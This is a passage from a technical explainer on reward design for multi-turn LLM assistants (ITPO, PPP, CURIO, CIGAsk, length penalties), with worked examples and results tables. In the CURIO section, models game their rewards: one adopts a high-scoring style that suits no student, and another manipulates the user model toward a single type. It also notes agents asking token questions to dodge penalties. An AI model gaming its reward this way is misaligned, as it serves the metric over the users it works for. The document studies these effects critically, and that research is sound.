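A small *η* gives nearly all of the score to the turn with the highest value, and a large *η* divides it almost equally. Wang and colleagues used 0.4. Suppose a tutor asks for a missing number, sets up the equation and then solves it, and the three turns have values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the final answer is right and scores 1, the question receives 0.58 and the other two turns receive 0.21 each. If the answer is wrong, all three receive nothing, even if the question was a good one. The program penalizes each turn separately for its own tokens.

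To check whether the credit made sense, three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of the 64 choices. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, and random picks would be expected to match 16. Norm-ITPO's result is decent for a model that learned only from final scores. But it learns which turns accompany success, whereas CollabLLM compares alternative replies to the same conversation.

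Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with a larger Qwen model simulating the user. Two of the three tasks are based on CollabLLM's and use 500 mathematics problems and 500 Medium articles. In the third, the model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis and advice. The table compares Norm-ITPO with training on only the final outcome. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it subtracts the average reward of the other conversations in the group from each conversation's reward and doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

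| Training | Maths: accuracy | Tokens | Documents: BLEU | Tokens | Medical: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 1,700 | 25.0 | 2,400 | 25.5 | 280 |
| PPO, outcome only | 26.8 | 1,360 | 40.6 | 840 | 58.4 | 720 |
| PPO, Norm-ITPO | 27.2 | 740 | 45.2 | 960 | 62.4 | 600 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 29.1 | 1,440 | 37.4 | 420 | 65.1 | 780 |
| RLOO, Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 620 | 44.8 | 1,040 | 69.2 | 620 |
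| GRPO, outcome only | 26.4 | 980 | 39.3 | 360 | 66.4 | 940 |
| GRPO, Norm-ITPO | 31.1 | 840 | 42.8 | 980 | 71.7 | 620 |

Norm-ITPO had the better task score in all nine comparisons. The improvements that Wang and colleagues emphasise are in the combined score, so they don't match the gains in the table. For documents with RLOO, BLEU rose by 20%, but the combined score rose by 12.0% because the model also wrote more. The biggest improvement was 34.4%, for RLOO in mathematics, where the combined score rose from 21.8 to 29.3. Accuracy contributed 3.4 of those 7.5 points, and shorter conversations contributed the other 4.1.

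The medical results show that a token penalty doesn't necessarily keep conversations short. The untrained doctor wrote only 280 tokens and scored badly, so training more than doubled the length of consultations. With GRPO and Norm-ITPO, the model wrote 340 more tokens and gained 46 points, while the penalty for those tokens was less than 2 points. The task score also discouraged padding, because the judge gave a correct diagnosis only 1 or 2 points out of 10 if the advice was buried in general tips about diet and sleep.

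Task success rose substantially in these experiments without a reward for interactivity, which is encouraging for developers who would rather not use one. The effect of the token penalty is less clear because every trained model had the same one. A run with *γ* set to zero would have shown how many tokens the penalty saved and whether it reduced accuracy.

### How much quality an extra token may buy

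Two of the GRPO results on document writing show how much the size of the penalty matters. One model was trained on the outcome alone, and the other was trained with an LLM judge dividing the credit among the turns.

| Credit | BLEU | Tokens | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 39.3 | 360 | 37.3 |
| Divided by an LLM judge | 42.5 | 1,060 | 37.2 |

The second model's documents were closer to the target articles, but it wrote almost three times as much, and the two models are equal on the combined score. Under this formula, a gain of 3 BLEU points offsets 700 more tokens, which take about two minutes to read. Some users would accept that trade and others wouldn't, but nobody asked them, and BLEU is too crude a measure of an article to show whether the trade is worthwhile.

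Wang and colleagues also give the token penalty, *γ*, as 0.000005, which would take half a point off a 100-point score for every 1,000 tokens, but their results imply 0.00005, or 5 points per 1,000 tokens. For example, the untrained model has an accuracy of 25.81 in mathematics and writes 1,700 tokens. Its combined score is reported as 17.29, whereas the stated penalty would give 24.96. Nearly every other row also fits the higher figure, so the lower one is probably a misprint, although the training runs could in principle have used a different value from the one used to calculate the results.

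With the token penalty stated in the text, the two document models would no longer tie, and the one that uses more tokens would lead by 41.9 to 39.1. The ranking changes at about 4.5 points per 1,000 tokens, just below the penalty the results imply. A developer who copied the stated penalty would train for a noticeably different balance between quality and length.

### Length penalties in reasoning models

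Developers have more experience with length penalties for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used one for Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. Among several answers to the same problem, the shortest earns a bonus of 0.5, the longest loses 0.5 and the rest fall in between. A wrong answer can lose points for length but gets no bonus for being short. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and the adjustment has full weight, even the longest correct answer scores 0.5, while a wrong one scores at most zero.

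The token penalties in CollabLLM and ITPO don't depend on whether the result is correct. In CollabLLM, a correct answer in a conversation that reaches the penalty cap earns 1 − 1 = 0 before the interactivity score is added. A wrong answer in a 100-token conversation earns −0.05 at the higher penalty factor, only 0.05 less.

Even Moonshot's version slowed learning early in training, so the company added the penalty only later in training. ThinkPrune, another method from 2025, gives no reward to an answer that exceeds a token limit, and tightens the limit in stages. It halved the length of a small model's reasoning on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while accuracy fell by about 2%. Later that year, NVIDIA researchers argued that a simple cut-off was underrated. With changes to the training algorithm, including how it normalised rewards, their method DLER shortened outputs by more than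 70% and was more accurate than earlier methods for shortening reasoning.

L1, from Carnegie Mellon University, puts a desired length in the prompt instead of assuming that shorter is better. In one version, the model loses 0.0003 points for every token above or below that length. This works well for an assistant whenever the user knows how long the result should be.

Reasoning models evidently write more than they need. But in these experiments a program could check the answers, so the researchers would have noticed if the model had cut something necessary. No such check exists to catch a shorter wedding speech that leaves out the story the family wanted to hear. The speech is also the product itself, whereas the working of a mathematics problem is only a means to the answer.

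### Useful questions and long guesses

A token penalty can favour asking or guessing, depending on how long the answer is. Suppose a draft takes 600 tokens. If the assistant first asks a 40-token question and the user answers in 30 tokens, the total is 670. A correct guess takes 600 tokens, but a wrong one takes 1,230, because the user writes a 30-token correction and the assistant writes the draft again. If the penalty counts both the user's and the assistant's tokens, asking uses fewer tokens on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above 11%.

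For a 50-token answer, the same question is worth asking only if the guess would be wrong more than 87% of the time. This is sensible, since people also tend to check before a big job and simply try a small one. ITPO's count leaves out the user's text, which lowers the threshold for the long draft to about 7%. It also lets the assistant ask the user to type a page of background without being penalized for its length.

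The token penalty does little to stop needless questions when the reward also includes interactivity. A pointless question and its answer might take 50 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.025 at CollabLLM's higher penalty factor. If the question leads the judge to raise the interactivity rating by one level, the reward rises by about 0.5, twenty times as much. ITPO has no interactivity bonus. On document tasks, it also has a safeguard against endless questions, because an assistant that only asks questions submits an empty document, which shares no words with the target.

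All of this assumes that the user notices a wrong guess and asks for a correction. If the user accepts the faulty draft or gives up, the conversation ends at 600 tokens, 70 fewer than if the assistant had asked a clarifying question. With a task-success reward, the points lost for the failure far outweigh that saving. If token cost were the only reward, the assistant would score best when dissatisfied users left without asking for a correction.

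## PPP: a reward based on the user's effort and preferences

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces PPP, a method that penalizes a question based on how much work it causes the user rather than on its length. PPP trains agents, which are language models that use tools such as a search engine or a code browser, and it treats asking the user as another tool. It is named for the three things it rewards: productivity (completing the task), proactivity (asking questions that take the user little effort) and personalization (asking them in the way the user prefers).

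### Precise requests made vague

Most datasets for testing agents contain fully specified requests, since the agent has to be able to solve the task from the request alone. In UserVille, the simulated environment that Sun and colleagues built for PPP, a language model first rewrites each request. It is instructed to keep at most one key detail and make the result "feel incomplete and fuzzy". The agent sees this version, while the user simulator keeps the original. Bug reports from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, shrink from an average of 194 words to 11. Questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research with a search tool, shrink from 97 words to 18.

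One original question asks which company in Nepal employed a certain author as a biotechnologist. It identifies him through details such as an article from 2021 with eight co-authors. The vague version is "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?" Many companies fit that description but only one counts as correct, so the agent needs luck or more information from the user.

As in CollabLLM, this produces only goals that are already formed but hidden from the model. A real person who describes a bug in 11 words may not know which other details matter, or may not have them.

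Training also includes one precise request for every 12 vague ones, so the agent gets some practice with users who say everything at once, which CollabLLM's training lacked.

### What counts as effort

One SWE-Bench report concerns a confusing error message from TimeSeries, a type of table for measurements over time. The vague version quoted the message but left out the steps that led to it. PPP's agent spent 14 turns trying to reproduce the error, failed, and asked the user what sequence of operations had caused it. The simulated user gave the steps from the original report, and the agent then fixed the bug.

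That was a low-effort question, because the answer was already in the full request. The user simulator sorts every question into one of three classes:

| Effort | What the question requires | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The full request contains the answer | +0.05 in total, if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | The full request doesn't contain the answer, and the user thinks about it and gives up ("I don't know") | −0.1 per question |
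| High | The user has to look elsewhere, for example in documentation or code | −0.5 per question |

The simulator also gets criteria for each type of task. In software tasks, a question is high-effort if answering it means inspecting or debugging the code. In research tasks, the agent may ask about the scope of the question but should look up the facts itself.

These classes measure whether the answer to the assistant's question is in a hidden document. This is a reasonable proxy for effort when the document is a thorough bug report, but it works less well when the user is still forming a goal. For a wedding speech, "What do you most want people to remember about her?" could be the most useful question an assistant asks, but PPP would penalize it if the written request didn't cover the answer. Like CollabLLM's interactivity score, the effort reward is hard to use with real users, because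 they don't supply a full request for the classifier to check against.

PPP gives an easy question the same bonus whether the user's reply solves the problem or changes nothing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question for the information the agent gains from it.

### Twenty preferences

Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about how the agent asks questions. Sun and colleagues used twelve in training and kept the other eight for testing. Full compliance adds 0.05 to the reward, and the penalties for violations vary widely.

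| Preference | Penalty | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 0.1 per violation | Training |
| Multiple-choice questions only | 0.5 per violation | Training |
| Questions only at the beginning | 1 for asking later | Training |
| No questions | 1 for asking any | Training |
| At least three questions | 1 for each question missing | Training |
| Questions in Italian | 0.5 per violation | Testing |
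| A joke in every question | 0.5 per violation | Testing |

An LLM judge checks whether the agent followed 14 of the preferences, using a short criterion for each, such as whether the question offers options. Simple rules cover the other six, mostly by counting the agent's questions or checking when it asked them. Two of those six, having no preference and being a professional, carry no penalty.

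When a user wants no questions, the penalty for asking one is as large as the reward for solving the task. If that user's request is also vague, the agent has to guess the missing details or find them on its own.

All 20 preferences concern the agent's questions. PPP can therefore teach an agent to ask shorter questions, for example, but it doesn't address disagreements about whether the finished work should be long or short, plain or ornate.

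### Three runs through the formula

The total reward for a run is

*R* = *R*(task) + *R*(effort) + *R*(preference)

PPP then clips the total, raising it to 0 if it is below 0 and lowering it to 1 if it is above 1. Suppose the user prefers short questions, and the agent attempts the same request three times. In the first attempt, it asks a short, low-effort question and solves the task. In the second, it asks a short, medium-effort question and also solves the task. In the third, it asks a long, high-effort question and fails.

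| Run | Task | Effort | Preference | Total | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Third | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.60 | 0 |

Clipping removes both bonuses from the first run, so it earns no more than a success without a bonus. It also removes the penalties from the third run, which would still have scored 0 with five such questions. The second run keeps its penalty, and a failed run with one short, low-effort question would keep its 0.10 in bonuses. If the agent can only solve or fail a task, clipping therefore lets good questions raise the reward only when it fails and bad questions lower it only when it succeeds. Partial credit for the task leaves more room for both kinds of question to affect the reward.

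The printed formula has a further oddity. PPP uses a version of GRPO, and the latest version of the paper gives the advantage as

*A* = (clipped *R* − average of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

where the average and the standard deviation use the rewards before clipping. For the three runs, this gives advantages of about +0.67, +0.61 and −0.63. With clipped rewards throughout, they would be +0.76, +0.65 and −1.41, so the printed formula discourages the failure less than half as strongly.

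It could even reinforce failure. If four runs all fail with totals of 0.10, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.45, their average is about −0.11. Every clipped reward is above that average, so the update would make all four failures more likely, including the one with the worst question. This result is so undesirable that the formula may be a misprint, and the training program may clip the rewards before averaging them.

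Sun and colleagues chose the sizes of the bonuses and penalties through preliminary trials. Without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per run, of which 51% were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81 questions, of which 90% were good, and with both it asked 1.10, of which 93% were good. The higher percentages are encouraging, but the number of good questions fell from 2.39 per run to 1.02. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* treats the balance between asking too little and too much as a central difficulty for such agents, since passive agents miss what users want and agents that ask for too much feedback annoy them.

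### Results on vague requests

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, with GPT-5-Nano simulating the user. One task was function localization, in which the agent reads a bug report and the code, then lists the functions that need editing. The task score is F1, which here measures the overlap between the agent's list and the functions in the actual fix. The test had 488 problems. The other task was BrowseComp-Plus, tested on 100 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong.

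The paper's introduction says that interaction raised F1 on vague localization requests from 44.1 to 64.5. An earlier version instead gives 44.1 as the score for vague requests and 64.5 for precise ones, both without interaction. If the earlier version is right, the 20-point gap is the F1 lost when details are missing, not the F1 gained by asking questions. This fits the main results better, because the trained agent averaged 56.3 on vague requests even when it could ask questions. Before training, the base model gained nothing from being able to ask.

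The main experiment used vague requests and averaged the results over all 20 preferences. Here "effort" is the percentage of runs that the simulator classed as low-effort overall. "Preference" is the percentage of runs that followed the user's preference, among runs in which the agent asked something.

| Model | Localization: task | Effort | Preference | BrowseComp-Plus: task | Effort | Preference |
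|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |
| PPP without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| PPP without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |

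The PPP-trained model averaged 16.7 points higher than the untrained model across all six scores. The abstract gives this figure as the lead over strong baselines including GPT-5, but PPP's lead over GPT-5 is 21.6 points.

Training on task success alone raised the localization score by 18.2 points, slightly more than PPP did. But adherence to preferences fell by 11.6 points, and by 16.6 on BrowseComp-Plus. The task reward didn't depend on whether the agent followed instructions about how to ask, so the agent got worse at following them, which it had previously done fairly well. This drop is the experiment's best argument for rewarding the interaction as well as the result.

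The table gives much less support to the idea that interaction rewards improve the result. On localization, the task reward alone produced the highest task score. On BrowseComp-Plus, PPP scored 1.2 points higher than the task reward alone, or about one question in 100. Adding only the preference reward to the task reward lowered the task score on both tests, and adding the effort reward as well raised it again. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents without the effort reward ask many hard questions instead of finding out what is blocking them. That could explain why the effort reward raised the score, but it doesn't show that either reward helped with the task overall.

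Removing the effort reward cut the effort score on localization from 75.6 to 37.8, below the untrained model's 43.7. The effort and preference rewards also interfere with each other, since each score was higher on localization when training left out the other reward. Every trained version kept the task reward, so the experiment can't show what an agent would learn from the effort and preference rewards alone.

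Two details of the scoring affect how to interpret the gains. If the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, the run counts as high-effort because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. But the run counts as low-effort if the agent asks one easy question before giving the same wrong answer. The trained agent asked at least one question in 100% of vague localization runs, up from 50% before training, so some of its higher effort score may come from avoiding the penalty for not asking. The preference score leaves out runs without questions, so an agent gets no credit for staying silent with a user who dislikes them.

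### How the agent's questions changed

During training, the average number of questions in a localization run rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. Low-effort questions increased throughout. Medium-effort questions increased at first and then declined, while high-effort ones stayed rare. Sun and colleagues think the agent first learned to ask more and then what to ask. When they removed the effort reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing, and the agent relied more on the user to do its work.

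The trained agent still asked few questions when the request was precise. This result is useful because agents in an earlier test, Ambig-SWE, struggled to tell incomplete tasks from complete ones, as *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes.

Adherence also improved on all eight preferences that the agent hadn't seen in training. Without the preference reward, some of these scores rose at first but fell after about 100 of the 200 training steps. The untrained model always asked its questions in JSON, a standard data format, when the user preferred it, but training without that reward lowered this score from 1.00 to 0.30. Most of the unseen preferences are also rules about format, such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas. The results therefore show that the agent learned to follow new instructions about its questions, but they don't show that it could infer what an individual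 user would like.

Sun and colleagues also tested the same agent with four other models simulating the user. Across all five simulators, the task score ranged only from 54.7 to 58.1, while the effort score ranged from 74.9 with GPT-4o to 89.5 with GPT-5. Even the lowest effort score is well above the untrained model's score with the original simulator, but the size of the improvement depends partly on which model simulates the user and classifies the questions.

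In a harder test, the agent trained on localization had to repair the bugs, and unit tests checked the result. On 100 vague reports, training raised its success rate from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per run instead of 0.1. On precise reports, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. Training therefore recovered only about a quarter of the success rate that the untrained agent lost when reports were vague, and may have slightly reduced the agent's ability to fix a well-described bug. With 100 problems, either change in success rate could be due to chance.

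### The study with people

In a 33-participant study of coding tasks, Sun and colleagues compared PPP with GPT-5 and the untrained Seed-OSS-36B. They report that training with simulated users significantly improved real users' satisfaction.

The participants could see the full bug report and a reference patch, the code change that had fixed the bug. Like the simulated user, they had the answers to the agent's questions in front of them. The study therefore tested whether people like working with the agent when they have the missing information. Someone who had only noticed that a program was failing might have found the same questions much harder, but the study didn't test that.

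Participants commented that PPP often asked clarifying questions and in many cases kept to restrictions such as a two-sentence limit, but that some of its questions were too general, repeated or in the wrong format. It could also get stuck in a loop when the user couldn't provide a requested detail, even though training penalized questions the user couldn't answer. Participants praised GPT-5 for quickly finding the right code from vague descriptions, so a capable agent can sometimes work out the missing details without asking.

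### What training on final success improves

The run with only a task reward shows that an agent can get better at a task while getting worse at dealing with the user. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between final success and the quality of single steps. Their tasks had no users, simulated or real. In one, DeepCoder-MT, the model submits a program, sees which unit tests fail and tries again, up to ten times. In another, FrozenLake, it has to cross a grid safely.

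Training mainly made the model better at recovering from errors. Zhu and colleagues took intermediate positions from runs by the model before and after training, and had each version propose 16 next steps from the same position. The trained version's steps were better on average in only 46.8% of the programming positions and 42.8% of the puzzle positions. When the researchers deliberately introduced a mistake first, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

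Recovery takes extra turns, so the advantage depended on how many turns the model had. The table shows the percentage of problems in the programming task that a small Qwen model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Training | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| GRPO, full turn limit | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| GRPO, varied turn limits | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |

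With only a quarter of the turns, the model did worse after ordinary training than with no training. This could matter for assistants, because a user's patience also limits the number of turns. In the programming task, unit tests find the errors automatically, but an assistant's user would have to find and explain them.

The last row shows BudgetMix, a remedy from Zhu and colleagues that varies the turn limit during training and gives the model the number of turns remaining, but leaves the reward unchanged. Across their four main tasks, it raised success by an average of 7.5 points at the tightest limit without reducing it at the full limit. A developer with a reliable task score could use this instead of penalizing each turn.

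Zhu and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps. Exact values helped in the puzzle, where a program could calculate the best move. But when GPT-5.6 Sol judged the steps, its scores didn't help consistently, especially on a more realistic test of tool use. PPP also uses a language model to judge single steps, but the task is easier because checking whether a bug report contains an answer doesn't require predicting how the rest of the run will go.

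## Rewards for informative questions: CURIO and CIGAsk

While PPP rewards a question for being easy to answer, several other methods reward it for what the model learns from the reply. They build on the value of information, which in decision theory is how much better a person can expect to do by finding something out before acting.

### What a question is worth

Of the 100 users who asked for something about their grandmother's life, 40 wanted an essay, 35 a speech and 25 a poem, so an assistant that guesses succeeds at most 40% of the time. If it asks which form the user wants, it can succeed every time, assuming it writes all three equally well. Asking raises the success rate by 0.6, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 0.6 of the value of a successful document. Few one-line questions are nearly that burdensome. But if 95 of the 100 users had wanted an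 essay, asking would raise the success rate by only 0.05, and many of them would probably prefer that the assistant just write one.

Some questions only narrow the choice. Suppose the assistant asks whether someone will read the text aloud, and the users who want a speech or a poem say yes. The assistant writes an essay for the 40 who say no and a speech for the 60 who say yes, which is right for 35 of them. It now succeeds 75% of the time, so the question is worth 0.35. In general,

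value = Σₐ *p*(*a*) × max *p*(*g* | *a*) − max *p*(*g*)

where *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*, *p*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g* and each maximum picks the likeliest goal.

A question can also be informative without improving the assistant's success rate. Suppose the assistant asks where the user's grandmother lived, and half the users say the countryside. Of those, 42% want an essay, compared with 38% of the rest, and an essay is the most popular choice in both groups. Either answer tells the assistant slightly more about the user, but it writes an essay in both cases and succeeds 40% of the time, the same as if it hadn't asked. A reward for information alone would still encourage this question a little.

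A task-success reward already reflects the value of good questions, because they lead to better results, but the model receives it only at the end of the conversation.

### CURIO: rewarding better guesses about the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, wanted assistants to adapt to people they know nothing about. They see two obstacles to learning this from a final score. First, the score gives little guidance about early turns. Second, when one group of users dominates the data, a model can earn a fairly high reward by serving that group without learning what the others want, as the assistant that only writes essays does.

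Their method, CURIO, adds a reward after every turn for learning about the user. It adapts the curiosity bonus that helps a program explore a video game, with the user as the thing to explore. Training involves four language models:

- The assistant is the model in training.
- The simulated user has a hidden type, such as a student who learns best from stories.
- The reward model scores the finished conversation.
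- The user model reads the conversation after each turn and estimates the probability of each possible type.

The simplest version of the added reward is

*r* = *b*(after the turn) − *b*(before the turn)

where *b* is the probability that the user model gives to the user's true type. Suppose this belief starts at 0.25, rises to 0.6 after the first turn and reaches 0.9 after the second. The two turns earn 0.35 and 0.30, or 0.65 in total. If the conversation continues for three more turns with the belief at 0.9, the total is still 0.65.

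Another version rewards the level of belief instead of the change. The same two turns then earn 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and three more turns of small talk bring the total to 4.2. This version rewards the assistant for keeping the user talking after it has learned everything it needs.

### A theorem about added rewards, and its limits

Wan and colleagues connect the change-based version with a result known as potential-based reward shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, which here means every point in a conversation. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is

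*F* = *γ* × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where *γ* is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that adding *F* to any reward leaves the best strategies unchanged. With belief as the potential and no discounting (*γ* = 1), *F* is CURIO's change-based reward. Wan and colleagues therefore expect it only to make a good strategy easier to learn. Rewards based on the level have no such guarantee.

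In the proof, adding up *F* over a whole conversation cancels every intermediate belief, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves the final belief minus the initial one. The initial belief is the same whatever the assistant does, so it can't affect the choice of strategy. The final belief does depend on the assistant, so the theorem holds only if it drops out too. This happens if conversations never end and discounting shrinks the last term to zero, or if the program sets the potential to zero when a conversation ends.

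Real conversations end, so this condition matters. Suppose an assistant can answer a request well without knowing the user's type. Answering at once earns a task reward of 1. Asking two personal questions first raises the belief from 0.25 to 0.9, but it lowers the task reward by 0.1 because it wastes the user's time.

| Strategy | Task reward | With belief change added | With belief change added and the potential zero at the end |
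|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ask first | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.65 |

The added reward makes asking the needless questions the better strategy. Setting the potential to zero at the end subtracts the final belief from the total reward and restores the original ranking of the strategies. Wan and colleagues describe CURIO's reward as the improvement in belief after each turn, so the total includes the final belief unless the training program subtracts it.

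Removing it gives every conversation that starts from the same belief the same total bonus, −0.25 in this example. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average, which would cancel this bonus, so it would have no effect on training. The corrected bonus can only help an algorithm that credits each turn separately.

### Results with CURIO

Wan and colleagues first tested CURIO on a task in which the assistant plays a health adviser who asks questions and then recommends an exercise strategy. Each simulated user's profile alone determines the correct strategy, so a program can check the recommendation. Leftover belief does little harm here, because an adviser that has identified the user can usually recommend the right strategy.

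| Training | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final result | 68.5% |
| The same with CURIO, best version | 87.5% |

The last two rows use the same kind of final reward, so comparing them shows what the added turn-by-turn reward contributes. The model given ordinary training did noticeably worse with users who weren't in the training set. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because it memorised links between users' superficial details and the strategies that had worked, while the model trained with CURIO learned to ask questions that tell users apart.

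A version of CURIO that needs less information reached about 84%, close to the best version. It rewards reductions in entropy, which measures how uncertain the user model is about the type. The developer must list the possible types but doesn't need to know which one is true.

In the second task, the assistant teaches a topic to a simulated student who prefers one style of teaching, such as stories or hands-on work. The student's preference matters, but so do clear explanations and a coherent lesson. Google's Gemini compared pairs of conversations for personalization and for overall quality. All the versions that used the student's true type improved personalization significantly. The entropy versions, however, taught one type of student very well and the other badly, insisting on hands-on exercises even after a student had asked for stories.

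Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They think the teacher learned to make the user model classify every student as the same type. Suppose a student likes stories and the user model starts with a 50% probability for each style. A lesson full of hands-on exercises might raise the probability of the hands-on style to 90%. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so the entropy version gives a reward of 0.37. The version based on the true type gives −0.40, because the probability of the correct style has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1.

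The change in entropy fits the theorem's formula as well as the change in belief does. If the theorem's conditions had held, neither could have made controlling the student a better strategy than it already was. The leftover final term may be part of the explanation, since it rewards a teacher for ending the lesson with a confident user model, right or wrong. The tasks also differ in their final reward. In the exercise task, a recommendation that suited the wrong type of user earned nothing, but Wan and colleagues' final reward for the teaching task ignored the student's type, so it did little to correct a teacher who had settled on the wrong one. The model from ordinary training also exploited that reward, adopting a "role-playing video" style that scored well but matched neither kind of student.

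Conversation quality depended on the version of the reward. The change-based rewards harmed quality less than the level-based ones, and only the reward for the change in the logarithm of belief produced significantly better conversations than ordinary training. Models trained with some versions wrote longer replies for no good reason. The abstract's claim that CURIO personalizes "while maintaining conversation quality" is true only of a well-chosen version.

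For an assistant that serves the public, the list of user types is the harder requirement. Exercise profiles and teaching styles come from a short list researchers wrote, but no such list exists for people who want something written for a wedding. CURIO also assumes that a user's type stays the same throughout the conversation. Fixed types are more plausible in a medical or educational service. A workshop paper, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reports that in a simulator with hidden user types, a small bonus for information early in the conversation helped a health coach identify users' traits sooner and reach their goals more often. The paper's pilot had seven real users, but this result comes only from the simulator.

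### CIGAsk: rewarding replies that lead to the answer

A developer can avoid listing types of user by measuring how much the reply helps with the task. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, does this for questions with a known correct answer. After the assistant asks for clarification and the user replies, a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and again without it:

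gain = log *p*(answer | conversation with the reply) − log *p*(answer | conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The program limits gains to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiplies them by 0.3, so the reward for this question is 0.33. A rise from 0.02 to 0.06 gives the same reward, although the model would still almost certainly answer wrong. CURIO's simplest reward, the change in probability, would be 0.4 for the first rise and 0.04 for the second.

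The same measure separates the questions about the grandmother fairly well. For a user who wants an essay, asking about the form raises the probability of an essay from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 0.92 nats. Asking about the countryside gains at most 0.05 nats, which is still slightly too high because the answer never changes what the assistant writes.

One financial test question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, was given the same question reworded, and answered with a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and found the correct figure, 73,260.

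#### Deciding whether to ask

The information gain exists only when the assistant asks a question, so a model that never asks gets no feedback from it. CIGAsk adds a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous.

| Request | Assistant asks | Assistant doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers give no bonus for staying silent on clear requests, so that only necessary questions earn a positive reward. But GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so only the difference between the rewards for asking and staying silent matters. Asking earns 0.6 more than silence on an ambiguous request and 0.3 less on a clear one. If the model assigns probability *p* to a request being ambiguous, the bonus favours asking when 0.6*p* > 0.3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. A reward of 0.3 for correct silence would raise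 that threshold to one half, so withholding it makes the model more likely to ask needless questions. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

The factor of 0.3 on the information gain, by contrast, has very little effect. CIGAsk applies GRPO's normalization to the gains separately from the rest of the reward, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the division almost cancels the factor. Subtracting the mean also gives a helpful question negative credit if the other questions in its group helped more on average.

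#### Results

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o played the user and was given the intended question. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B with supervised fine-tuning on about 1,300 conversations, then applied reinforcement fine-tuning with different parts of the reward. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

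| Training | F1 | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; prompted to ask when necessary | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Answer score | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer score and information gain | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score and ambiguity bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

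Rewarding only the answer improved the model, but it hardly ever asked questions. The ambiguity bonus taught it to ask, and the information gain reward seems to have improved its questions. In conversations where the model asked a question, F1 was 70.0 with the bonus but no information gain reward, and 76.8 with both. Removing the information gain reward did much more damage in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which asked questions about as often, but whose answers after asking were almost all wrong.

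CIGAsk still asks too often, according to the dataset's labels. If the test set has the same share of ambiguous requests as the dataset, 16 of every 100 requests are ambiguous, and the model asks about 14 of them. It also asks about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions are unnecessary. It correctly decides whether to ask 76 times, while a model that never asked would be correct 84 times. The answers improve anyway, probably because the simulated user replies patiently to every question, so an unnecessary one rarely makes the answer worse.

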